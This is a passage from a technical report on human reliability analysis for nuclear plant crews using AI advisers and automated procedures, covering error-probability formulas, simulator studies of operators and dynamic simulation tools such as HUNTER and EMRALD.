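Here *d* is the chance that the operator would make the right diagnosis without advice, and *q* is the chance that the computer is wrong. The operator keeps a right diagnosis despite wrong advice with probability *k*, and abandons a wrong diagnosis after right advice with probability *r*. Lee and colleagues assumed *k* and *r* are both 50 percent for a skilled operator and 30 percent for a novice.

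Suppose a skilled operator is right 98 percent of the time and the computer 99 percent. The three terms are 0.9702, 0.0049 and 0.0099, which add up to 0.985, so diagnosis errors fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. If the computer is also wrong 2 percent of the time, the benefit disappears. With these values of *k* and *r*, the computer helps only if it makes fewer errors than the operator.

A novice with the same 2 percent error rate needs an even more accurate computer, one that is wrong no more than 0.9 percent of the time. Under Lee and colleagues' assumptions, novices catch fewer of the computer's errors and accept fewer of its corrections.

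Lee and colleagues put these relationships into a Bayesian network with 15 instruments and four possible plant states. The table gives their probabilities that a skilled operator fails to shut the reactor down.

| Aids | Diagnosis system right 99.9% | Right 99% | Right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0174 | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |
| Diagnosis system only | 0.0140 | 0.0166 | 0.0292 |
| Computerised procedures only | 0.0139 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
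| All aids | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |

The 95 percent system on its own makes failure about two-thirds more likely. When it is combined with all the other aids, the operator still does slightly worse than with no aids, and clearly worse than with computerised procedures alone. Those procedures help mainly by letting the operator check off each step, which has nothing to do with diagnosis. An analyst who gives credit for a package of tools should therefore find out which of them produces the benefit.

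Lee and colleagues describe their model as a feasibility study and ask for experiments to support it. It models one operator instead of a crew. Its formula also treats the operator's errors and the computer's as independent, which is doubtful in an accident where both may rely on the same failed sensors.

### Rejecting wrong advice

The *PSA Integration* page of Hildebrandt's wiki sets out a simpler tree for AI advisers, in which the advice is right or wrong and the operator follows or overrides it. Following right advice and overriding wrong advice count as successes, and the other two combinations count as potential errors.

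This leaves out several ways to fail. A crew that rejects wrong advice still has to find the right action, with less time than before. A crew that accepts right advice can open the wrong valve. Analysts therefore need a failure probability at the end of each branch:

| Advice | Crew's response | Chance of that response | Chance the task then fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
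| Right | Rejects | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Wrong | Follows | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The crew fails with probability 0.005 after correct advice and 0.3 after wrong advice. In one-fifth of the failures after wrong advice, the crew had rejected the advice. The wiki's tree would count all of these failures as successes.

There is some evidence that operators lose time when they depart from a computer's instructions. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes the French N4 reactors, where a computer selects the emergency procedure from the state of the plant. During a 1998 incident at Civaux 1, the operators decided to take actions that the procedure did not require, and working outside the system delayed them. The paper also cites a Halden simulator study in which 67 percent of crews' deliberate departures from the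 current procedure step had positive consequences. This evidence gives an analyst little basis for assuming that departures always succeed or always fail.

### The break-even point

The four branches reduce to one formula:

HEP = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

The adviser gives wrong advice with probability *q*. The crew fails with probability *a* after right advice and *b* after wrong advice, so the human error probability (HEP) is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. With *a* = 0.005, *b* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.01, the HEP is 0.00495 + 0.003, or about 0.008. If the same crew fails with probability 0.02 without an adviser, the adviser reduces the HEP by about 60 percent.

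To find where the benefit disappears, the analyst sets the HEP equal to the unaided value, *h*, and solves for *q*:

*q* = (*h* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) = 0.015 / 0.295 ≈ 0.05

An adviser that is wrong more than about one time in 20 therefore makes this crew less reliable. Bye remarks that AI engineers may talk about answers that are correct 94 percent of the time, which may be good enough in other fields. For this crew, that accuracy would give an HEP of about 0.023, slightly worse than with no adviser.

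The same calculation gives the multiplier an analyst would need to represent the adviser with a PSF. It is 0.4 when *q* is 1 percent and about 1 when *q* is 5 percent. A multiplier can reproduce the result for a single action, but the analyst has to work through the branches to find the right multiplier.

According to *PSA Integration*, preliminary analysis shows that the AI's reliability and operators' readiness to follow it without checking dominate the uncertainty. The example only partly supports this. Because *q* and *b* are multiplied together, doubling either adds about 0.003 to the HEP, while doubling *a* adds 0.005. Analysts may still be much less sure of *q* and *b* than of *a*, but they also need evidence that crews given correct advice perform as well as assumed.

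None of these parameters has been measured. The wiki's summary of *Report 5*, the HRA report in Hildebrandt's series, says that all the report's values are illustrative because nobody had data from nuclear AI evaluations as of April 2026. *PSA Integration* suggests using pessimistic values and checking whether the adviser still helps. At the most pessimistic value of *b*, which is 1, the crew always fails after wrong advice, and the break-even point falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, about 200 representative accidents without wrong advice would show that the rate of wrong advice is below this limit. The analyst would then need no evidence about how the crew responds to wrong advice, but would still need evidence for *a*.

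### When reliability changes the crew's behaviour

A more accurate adviser may not lower the HEP, because *b* may rise as *q* falls. Crews have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that even highly accurate systems lead experts to do less independent verification, although his subject is safety and regulatory work rather than control rooms. In the example, if *q* falls from 0.01 to 0.005 while *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the HEP stays at about 0.008.

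Crews' habits may change quickly. Fernandes and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which operators used a partly automated procedure with a paper copy beside them. Most checked the computer against the paper at first, then stopped. In a later study, operators who had already learned the system together never used the paper. Both groups may have been right to trust the system, but fewer checks could mean a higher *b*.

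Bye suggests that a language model could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert, which he calls a "wild idea". Under the formula, if the plant deliberately raised *q* from 0.01 to 0.06, *b* would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.05 just to keep the HEP unchanged. Bad advice in a training simulator might have some of the same effect on the crew without adding risk at the plant.

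### Missing advice and lost skill

The formula so far leaves out accidents in which the advice is missing, late or obviously wrong. If this happens with probability *m*, and the crew then fails with probability *u*, the formula becomes:

HEP = (1 − *q* − *m*)*a* + *qb* + *mu*

At first *u* may equal the old unaided value of 0.02. After years with the adviser it may be higher, because the crew has had less practice at diagnosing accidents. Skogstad and colleagues list skill degradation, boredom and loss of motivation among the possible effects of relying on AI. They warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about operators who rarely act but must still take over.

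Suppose lost skill doubles *u* to 0.04. If the adviser is missing only 2 percent of the time, the HEP is still below 0.009. Now suppose a power failure leaves the adviser without data in half of the accidents it causes:

| Crew's skill without the adviser | HEP when advice is missing half the time |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (*u* = 0.02) | 0.015 |
| Reduced (*u* = 0.04) | 0.025 |

If the operators' skill has declined, the plant is worse off in these accidents than if it had never had the adviser. The analyst therefore can't use one value of *m* for the whole PRA. The initiating event may also disable the adviser. If the plant can keep running while the adviser is out of service, the PRA also needs an HEP for that period, and the old value of 0.02 may be too low.

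A crew with wrong advice may not realise that it has to manage alone, as a crew without advice does. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, draw a similar distinction for automation. In a "passive takeover", the system detects that it can't handle the situation and prompts the operator to take control. In a "proactive takeover", the system has failed without detecting it, and the operator has to find the problem first. If the operator fails to take over, the recorded error is the same in both cases, but the two takeovers require different thinking. Cheng and colleagues found little discussion of automation performance or trust in the research on digital control rooms.

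A developer can use this difference by letting the adviser decline to answer when its confidence is low. In the example, replacing wrong advice with no advice lowers the chance of failure by 0.28 in that accident, while withholding right advice raises it by 0.015. The adviser could therefore withhold about 18 right answers for every wrong one and still leave the crew better off. If lost skill has raised *u* to 0.04, the number falls to about 7, because a crew less able to manage alone benefits less from having no advice in place of wrong advice and is harmed more by losing right advice.

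### Automated procedures

Computerised procedures raise similar questions, and some plants already use them. Fernandes and colleagues use the three types in an engineering standard, IEEE 1786:

- Type 1 shows the written procedure on a screen.
- Type 2 adds live plant data and can work out whether the conditions for a step are satisfied.
- Type 3 can also operate equipment, and may carry out a sequence of steps itself.

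A Type 2 system can give wrong advice, much as an AI adviser can. Crews may find it hard to notice a wrong indication that matches what they expect, which is a reason to give plausible errors a higher *b* than surprising ones. Crews have also lost track of their place in the procedure after losing the computer, so an analyst should include the switch back to paper in *u*.

Type 3 systems change which errors matter, because an automated procedure may carry out steps a crew might leave out. Fernandes and colleagues are most interested in adaptive procedures, which move work between the computer and the crew as conditions change. They see two difficulties for HRA.

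One difficulty is the number of possible scenarios. If either the crew or the computer can perform each of ten steps, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to divide the work. If the computer starts and can hand over only once, there are 11. Fernandes and colleagues suggest first analysing every step as if the crew performed it, then adding variants for the transfers of control. They think an ordinary event tree might still work if the conditions for a transfer stay within the modelled scenario. A plant could therefore make the analysis much easier by limiting when the computer can hand over.

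The other difficulty, which they consider potentially harder, is that nobody knows how a crew's performance changes with its share of the work. A crew that has carried out the first six steps may understand the plant better than one that has watched the computer do them, so the seventh step could need a different human error probability (HEP) in each case, and adding branches can't supply those values.

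### Hard accidents

The examples so far have used one value each for *q* and *b*, but both are likely to be higher in hard accidents. The adviser can misinterpret an unusual combination of faults because its training data had few similar cases, and the crew can do so because they have rarely practised it. A faulty sensor can mislead both. Time pressure also leaves the crew less opportunity to check the advice.

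This example keeps the earlier averages but divides the accident into an easy version and a hard one:

| | Easy version | Hard version | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accidents | 90% | 10% | |
| Chance of wrong advice (*q*) | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.01 |
| Failure after right advice (*a*) | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Failure after wrong advice (*b*) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| HEP without adviser | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.02 |
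| HEP with adviser | 0.0045 | 0.074 | 0.0115 |

Putting the average values into the formula gave an HEP of 0.008. The correct figure is 0.0115, over 40 percent higher. The adviser still helps on average, but the crew performs slightly worse with it in the hard version, where they most need help.

The difference comes from how the analyst averages *b*. More than four-fifths of the wrong advice occurs in the hard version, so the average *b* when the adviser is wrong is 0.66. Researchers who planted wrong advice in a representative mix of simulated accidents would measure 0.3 instead. To measure 0.66, they would need to plant it in the kinds of accident where the adviser tends to be wrong.

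Existing HRA methods may help find those accidents. Analysts use ATHEANA, which the NRC developed in the 1990s, to search for situations that make an error likely. Hildebrandt's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends starting with ATHEANA to look for accidents in which AI advice makes the wrong action look right. The paper then recommends using IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, to work out how the crew could fail, and SPAR-H to calculate the HEP.

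IDHEAS-ECA divides a task into mental functions such as detection, understanding, decision-making and teamwork. Hildebrandt considers teamwork the most natural place to model a person working with an AI, so he takes seriously the option that Skogstad and colleagues called science fiction. *Report 5* classifies accepting wrong advice as a failure of decision-making and failing to resolve a disagreement with the AI as a failure of teamwork.

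Hildebrandt says all three methods need structural changes before they can represent this interaction, while Bye expects existing methods to remain usable. They may be addressing different parts of the problem. An analyst can use an existing method to estimate how often a crew fails after wrong advice, as Bye expects, but only if the method first treats wrong advice as a separate situation.

### Several actions, one adviser

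The case for branches is strongest when the crew has to take more than one action. In the earlier example, the crew can restart the auxiliary feedwater pumps by hand before resorting to feed and bleed. Each action now has *a* = 0.005, *b* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.01, and one diagnosis from the adviser affects both.

An analyst who represents the adviser with a PSF gets an HEP of 0.008 for each action. Multiplying the unrounded values gives 0.000063 for the chance that the crew fails at both. The branching model keeps right and wrong advice separate:

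- Right advice: 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025
- Wrong advice: 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009

The total is about 0.00092, nearly 15 times higher. Without an adviser, a crew that failed independently at the two actions would fail at both with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. So the adviser reduces the error in each action by 60 percent but more than doubles the chance of failing at both. To break even, it would have to be wrong in no more than about 0.4 percent of accidents, instead of 5 percent.

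The comparison is somewhat biased against the adviser, because an unaided crew can also carry a wrong idea from the first action to the second. If unaided crews did this often enough, the adviser would still help. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence for successive human actions, but *Report 5* points out that they can't represent an earlier action, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response together.

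An event tree can handle this if the analyst puts the branch for right or wrong advice before both actions, so that every later human error probability depends on that branch. If the crew might consult the adviser again after the first failure, the analyst also needs the probability that the adviser repeats its mistake. A program that receives the same readings may well give the same answer, so the second consultation shouldn't count as an independent check.

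## What simulator studies show about crews using automation and AI advice

The adviser formula needs the probability that a crew fails after receiving right advice (*a*) and after receiving wrong advice (*b*). Accidents are too rare to provide either number, so analysts have to rely on simulators, where many crews can face the same accident. The 1990 trial of EPRI's procedure tracker was an early example. Later researchers tested automated procedures on nuclear operators and an AI adviser on chemical engineering students. Their results help a little in estimating *a*, but analysts still have to guess *b* because none of the plant experiments below was designed to give people wrong advice.

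### Automated procedures at Halden

Psychologists often expect that the more an automated system does, the better people will perform while it works and the worse they will perform when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier review of 18 studies, which found that people with more automation did routine tasks better and had a lighter workload, but understood the situation less well and coped worse with failures. In the formula, more automation would lower *a* and raise *b*.

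The review had little evidence from professional operators in realistic settings, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The data came from a 2002 experiment at Halden, in which crews ran test procedures on a reactor's pressure relief system. Eight crews in each condition worked either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. A valve then failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

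Crews with more automation did not handle the failed valve significantly worse, and they scored better on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. In their ratings, however, operators reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased.

Wickens and colleagues rejected the conclusion. For a risk analyst, their most important objection is that the procedure system never failed. A crew with a broken valve and a working aid is much like a crew given correct advice, so the experiment bears on *a*. To measure *b*, the researchers would have had to make the system recommend a wrong step or hide a warning.

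They also doubted the awareness measure, which was based on operators' answers about how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island, who thought an open relief valve had closed, might have done well on such a test.

Eight crews per condition may also be too few to reveal a difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, one crew in eight failed when working by hand and four in eight failed with the most automation. If these were two separate groups, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.28, well above the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the failure rate had quadrupled. A finding of "no significant difference" in an experiment of this size is therefore weak evidence that automation does no harm.

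Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already reanalysed this experiment along with three others. In one of them, run in 2002 on a simulator at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on how people handled failures. The participants worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. One slide describes them as mostly engineers and a later one as licensed operators, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a real crew.

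In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation started a simulated reactor from cold and brought it up to 50 percent power, and the operators helped when a system failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. The researchers searched the data for moments when crews had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew was still involved. They asked experts to examine the 17 closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

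The oldest experiment, from 1998, shows a problem with using a PSF for "level of automation". Experts had sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by measuring how often and for how long the automatic devices acted. Depending on how they combined these measures, they could justify almost any classification. Two analysts using such a PSF could therefore reasonably give the same scenario different multipliers.

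All four studies compare times, scores and ratings. An analyst can't get an HEP from them, because an HEP requires a count of the crews that failed at a defined action.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. The experiments tested displays that show operators what automation is doing and why, which developers often hope will help operators catch a machine's mistakes. Crews performed better with the displays in the first two experiments, which showed what individual devices were doing, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own display, and the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise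 caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that behaves like an agent.

An AI adviser only recommends actions, but it seems closer to the automation in the third experiment. An analyst who gives an adviser a better ergonomics rating for explaining its recommendations would need evidence from that adviser's own display.

The evidence from outside nuclear plants is mixed too. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship-steering task in which people tried to avoid collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. When the instructions explained which information the aid relied on, people followed it more often and performed better. Showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation did not help. Anyone planning to reduce *b* by displaying a confidence estimate, such as "70 percent confident", next to a diagnosis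 should probably test whether it works first.

### An AI adviser in a formaldehyde plant

The most detailed evidence on an AI adviser comes from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the set-up. Ninety-two people volunteered, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. They had about an hour of training and another hour for three scenarios. The plant had 80 alarms, and the researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23:

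- Group 1 had procedures on paper and an alarm list with no priorities.
- Group 2 had the same paper procedures, but colours showed which alarms were urgent.
- Group 3 had coloured alarms and procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything in Group 3 plus the AI adviser.

The comparison between Groups 3 and 4 therefore isolates the effect of the adviser.

The adviser combines two programs. The first is an influence diagram, a Bayesian network that also includes possible actions and how bad their consequences would be. It compares the plant's readings with expected values, infers what has failed and looks for the best action over the next ten minutes. It might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. The second program was trained by trial and error in the simulator and picks an exact value, such as 5.6. The adviser discards that value if it falls outside the recommended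 range, which is a small example of confinement. The participant sees the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps.

The scenarios became harder as the session went on. In the first, an automatic pressure controller failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow to a storage tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that was slow to start. In the third, a temperature controller failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator could fix the fault.

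*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 participants, including 21 each in Groups 3 and 4. The table compares the group with the adviser to the group without it.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Faster | Faster | No significant difference |
| Time to recover the plant | Faster | Faster | Not applicable |
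| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Accuracy of the setting | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
| Consequences for the plant | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The adviser made people faster in the two easier scenarios, but it did not significantly change how many failed in any scenario. Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" in those two scenarios, but they defined that measure by recovery time, so this is mostly the same finding.

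In the first scenario, almost everyone succeeded with or without the adviser, so it had little room to help. The third had plenty of room. Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the data, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, and used each to estimate the chance of success. Here are the same estimates as failure probabilities:

| Scenario and model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
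|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, network | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 1, regression | 6% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 2, network | 31% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| 2, regression | 21% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| 3, network | 78% | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| 3, regression | 69% | 62% | 57% | 55% |

The network and the regression give different results for scenario 3, where help would matter most. In the network, the adviser made failure slightly more likely and people with paper procedures and coloured alarms did best, whereas in the regression the adviser group did best.

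The regression is probably less reliable than the network on this point. Its single coefficient for "group" treats the four groups as steps on a scale from 1 to 4, so it tends to show steady improvement or decline and is poorly suited to showing that Group 2 did best. The network has no such restriction, but with about 21 people per group, its estimates could easily be off by a lot. Neither model is good evidence that the adviser reduced errors in the alarm flood.

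The evidence for colouring the alarms is better. In scenario 3, Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on those two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05. The experiment is worth repeating with real operators, especially because coloured alarms are much easier to model in a PRA than an AI adviser.

A group of 21 is also too small to rule out a useful benefit from the adviser. If the adviser cut failures from 60 to 40 percent, an experiment of this size would miss the improvement about three times in four. The researchers would need nearly 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

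### What participants did with the advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion, and that others skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to fix the problem. An analyst who uses the advice formula makes the simpler assumption that the crew receives the advice and then follows or rejects it.

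Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures and used the AI only when they were short of time. Some tried to follow both and thought they conflicted, although the two mostly contained the same guidance in different forms. These participants became confused, trusted the AI less and stopped using it. Most plants would presumably keep their approved procedures and add an AI adviser beside them, so they could have the same problem.

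Amazu and colleagues don't report how many people did each of these things, so we can't estimate a probability from their observations. But the observations do make an assumption like "98 percent of crews follow correct advice" look optimistic, at least for a new tool.

Interface mistakes also affected the results. One participant trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead of the close button because both were blue. An analyst would be wrong to count this as a failure of the adviser or of the participant's diagnosis.

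These observations complicate Stein's argument that accurate AI leads experts to check less, because many of the students ignored good advice from the adviser. However, they had worked with it for about an hour, and Stein's concern is more relevant to people who have used a reliable tool for years.

Other results from the same simulator fit his argument better. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 students with and without the AI. Eye tracking showed that students with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures during a critical alarm. They acted faster and reported less workload, but their situation awareness was lower. (The abstract's claim that awareness increased contradicts the results.) The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

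Looking less at the procedures may be a sensible response to good advice, so it doesn't show automation bias by itself. To show bias, researchers have to test whether people accept advice they should have rejected. The Abbas experiment could not show this, because the researchers designed it so that following the AI would be best. They measured how far each participant's settings differed from the AI's, and larger differences went with worse consequences. If the AI were faulty, the people who made the worst decisions could score well on this measure.

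In the second scenario, the adviser first wrongly attributed the problem to the automatic controller. About ten seconds later, when the flow had not recovered, it changed its diagnosis to the nitrogen supply. Because the program corrected this error quickly and by itself, an analyst can learn little from it about a crew whose adviser stays wrong for half an hour.

### Predicting a correct alarm response

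The 2025 analysis also looked for signs in the plant's own records that an operator was about to fail. A control system already logs alarms and button presses, while eye trackers and heart-rate monitors can be intrusive. If these logs predicted errors well, a plant could warn a supervisor in time to help.

Amazu and colleagues used a Bayesian network to measure how much each variable reduced the uncertainty about whether a participant would make an error. The number of alarms was the most informative, with a score of 0.26, followed by the scenario at 0.20. The number of alarms participants acknowledged scored 0.08, the number of plant displays they opened 0.05, response time 0.04, and support group only 0.01. Reaction time did not reduce the uncertainty at all, which weakens the case for treating a faster first action as evidence of a lower HEP.

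The network classified 89.5 percent of cases correctly. Always predicting success would have been correct in about 72 percent of cases, because those contained no error. Predicting failure in scenario 3 and success in the others would have been correct in about 82 percent, judging by the network's own failure probabilities. The behavioural data therefore added perhaps only seven or eight percentage points to the accuracy possible from knowing the scenario alone.

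The number of alarms is also partly a result of the error, since more alarms go off if a participant lets the reactor overheat. A count over the whole scenario can therefore include alarms caused by the outcome it is meant to predict. A fairer test of a warning system would use only the first few minutes of data.

When questionnaire responses were added, self-rated situation awareness and a workload score became strong predictors, and the number of alarms was no longer a predictor. Participants gave these ratings after each scenario, when they may have had a good idea of how it had gone. Training and familiarity with the process did not help predict errors, but nearly all the participants were students with the same hour of training, so these factors varied little. This result is therefore not a reason to delete the training PSF.

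### Which parts of the advice tree have numbers

The table compares the quantities in the advice formula with the evidence from these experiments.

| Quantity | Measured value | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrong advice (*q*) | None | The Halden procedure system did not fail, and the formaldehyde researchers treated the AI's advice as ideal |
| Failure after right advice (*a*) | About 2–3%, 9–11% and 55–69% in the three formaldehyde scenarios | Students, one plant, and estimates from fitted models |
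| Failure after wrong advice (*b*) | None | No one planted wrong advice |
| Failure without the adviser (*h*) | About 1–4%, 13–14% and 57–64% in the same scenarios | As for *a* |
| Chance that advice is missing (*m*) | None | The experiments did not test how often the adviser would be unavailable |
| Failure when advice is missing (*u*) | None | Group 3 never had an adviser to lose |

Two of the six quantities have values, and both come from people who don't run plants. Their failure rates in the alarm flood, 55 and 69 percent, are far above the usual range for HEPs. Licensed crews train for years, work in teams and would probably do better, so using these rates in a PRA would make little sense. The ratio between Groups 3 and 4 might transfer better, since both groups were students. But in scenario 3 the network gives a ratio of about 1.1 and the regression about 0.96, so an analyst who used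 it as a multiplier could not tell whether the adviser should raise or lower the HEP.

None of these plant experiments used a language model. Hildebrandt reported a lack of nuclear AI data, which suggests that a table for newer tools would have no more entries than this one.

### How many crews an experiment needs

Suppose that 20 licensed crews use an adviser in a simulated loss of feedwater and all of them start feed and bleed in time. It would be tempting to conclude that the HEP is close to zero. But the calculation used earlier for testing AI tools gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 14 percent, or nearly one failure in seven. The bound falls slowly as the number of crews rises:

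| Crews, all successful | 95% upper bound on the HEP |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Running 20 crews through three accidents each isn't equivalent to testing 60 crews, because a crew that misreads one accident may be more likely to misread the next. The three accidents may also need different HEPs.

Analysts can still use a small experiment by combining it with an earlier estimate, as they do with pump failure data. Suppose an analyst starts with a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01 and gives it the weight of half a failure in 50 attempts (invented numbers). If crews then succeed in all 20 simulator trials, the estimate falls to 0.5 / 70, or about 0.007. This is a drop of less than a third, so the result still depends mostly on the basis for the original 0.01.

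Measuring *b* is much easier than measuring *a*, because crews probably fail often after wrong advice. Suppose that researchers plant a wrong diagnosis and 10 of 20 crews fail. The 95 percent range for *b* is then about 27 to 73 percent. Even across this wide range, the earlier invented example, with *a* = 0.005 and *q* = 0.01, gives an HEP between 0.008 and 0.012. The unaided HEP was 0.02, so the adviser would be worth having at either end of the range. If the researchers instead give all 20 crews right advice and see no failures, *a* could still be as high as 0.14, seven times the unaided HEP.

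With only 20 crews available, researchers would therefore learn more about the adviser's value by giving the crews wrong advice. Plant experiments so far have mostly studied crews whose aid was working, and measuring the aid's value in that case takes hundreds of crews.

Data from regular training could help with *a*. The NRC collects operators' simulator training results in a database called SACADA, and training sessions happen whether or not anyone is running an experiment. The data can help with a particular adviser only once crews train with it, and instructors would have to record what advice the crew received and whether it was right.

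Once planted wrong advice has misled a crew, the crew will probably check all of the adviser's advice for the rest of the day, and its later results would make *b* look too low. Each crew may therefore supply only one good measurement for each adviser, and the researchers have to make sure that it doesn't warn the next crew.

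## Simulating plant, automation and operators together over time

An event tree can have a branch for right or wrong advice, but it doesn't track time, so advice that arrives at minute 2 follows the same branch as the same advice at minute 12. In a dynamic simulation, which the NRC calls dynamic PRA, the analyst runs a model of the plant, its automation and its operators forward in time, and the simulation determines the order of events. Engineers first used this method to model physical quantities and control signals, often in fast reactors. They later added influences on the crew's decisions, including some that change during an accident, such as stress.

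### What the clock changes

As in EPRI's response-time formula, the crew fails if it needs more time than the plant allows. Suppose 20 minutes are available, and the crew's response time is lognormal with a median of 10 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.6. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.)

P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(20 / 10) / 0.6 ) = 1 − Φ(1.16) ≈ 0.12

Now suppose that automation was doing the job and failed without an alarm. The plant's clock starts at the failure, but the crew can't respond until somebody notices. If this slow takeover raises the median to 15 minutes, the result is:

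P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(20 / 15) / 0.6 ) = 1 − Φ(0.48) ≈ 0.32

An extra five-minute delay in noticing makes failure about two and a half times as likely, even if the crew does everything right afterward. The delay could be much longer at a reactor with nobody on site.

The timing of advice also matters. Suppose the crew waits for the advice before acting, and correct advice leaves them with a median of 5 minutes' work, with the same spread.

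| Advice arrives | Time left | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | 18 minutes | 2% |
| Minute 5 | 15 minutes | 3% |
| Minute 10 | 10 minutes | 12% |
| Minute 12 | 8 minutes | 22% |

Without an adviser, the crew was too late 12 percent of the time, so waiting for advice does harm if it comes after minute 10. A real crew would probably start its own diagnosis while waiting, and the analyst would have to model that too.

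Actions that must fit in the same limited time also affect each other. Suppose feed and bleed must be running by minute 40, and the crew first tries to restart the auxiliary pumps but fails. Each job takes a median of 10 minutes. An analyst who subtracts 10 minutes for the first job leaves 30 for the second and gets a failure probability of about 3 percent. But a crew that spends 25 minutes on the pumps has only 15 left. Averaging over all the times the first job might take gives a failure probability of about 8 percent. If a crew that is slow at one job is equally slow at the other, the probability is 12 percent.

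An analyst can work this out by hand for two actions, but it gets much harder with ten actions and equipment that fails partway through. UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview* says one advantage of simulation is a more realistic picture of how the plant responds, and so of how much time operators have.

Trust can change during an accident as well. Suppose 90 of 100 crews accept an adviser's first diagnosis, which is wrong, and the adviser corrects itself five minutes later. If crews still accepted 90 percent of its advice, 81 of the 90 would accept the correction. If the mistake cut acceptance to 40 percent, only 36 would, and the other 54 would have to diagnose the accident themselves after losing five minutes. An event tree with a single probability of accepting advice can't represent this drop in acceptance.

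### One run with HUNTER and EMRALD

INL's simulated operator is called HUNTER, the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability. The first version used a form of SPAR-H in which the software calculated the effects of the PSFs itself (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022, *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool*). The simulated operator follows the plant's existing procedures, an approach that Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2022) present in *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* as a way to simplify the analysis. Each procedure step breaks down into small units, such as checking a reading or pressing a control, each with its own time and error probability.

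EMRALD (Event Modeling Risk Assessment using Linked Diagrams), also from INL, can simulate the plant. The analyst draws each component as a set of states, such as "standby", "running" and "failed", and lists the events that move it from one state to another. The software samples random times for the possible events, jumps to the earliest one, updates the states and repeats.

In a hypothetical simulation run, the plant has a learned controller for the auxiliary feedwater valves and an AI adviser, both of which the analyst would have to build into the model.

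1. **Minute 0.** The plant loses main feedwater. The reactor shuts down, the auxiliary pumps start, and the simulated operator opens the emergency procedure.
2. **Minute 3.** A random draw makes the controller fail. It closes the valves but still reports that it is healthy. The plant model calculates that feed and bleed has to be running by minute 30.
3. **Minute 8.** The simulated operator reaches the step for checking the steam generator level. The draw for this step produces no reading error, so the operator sees that the level is low.
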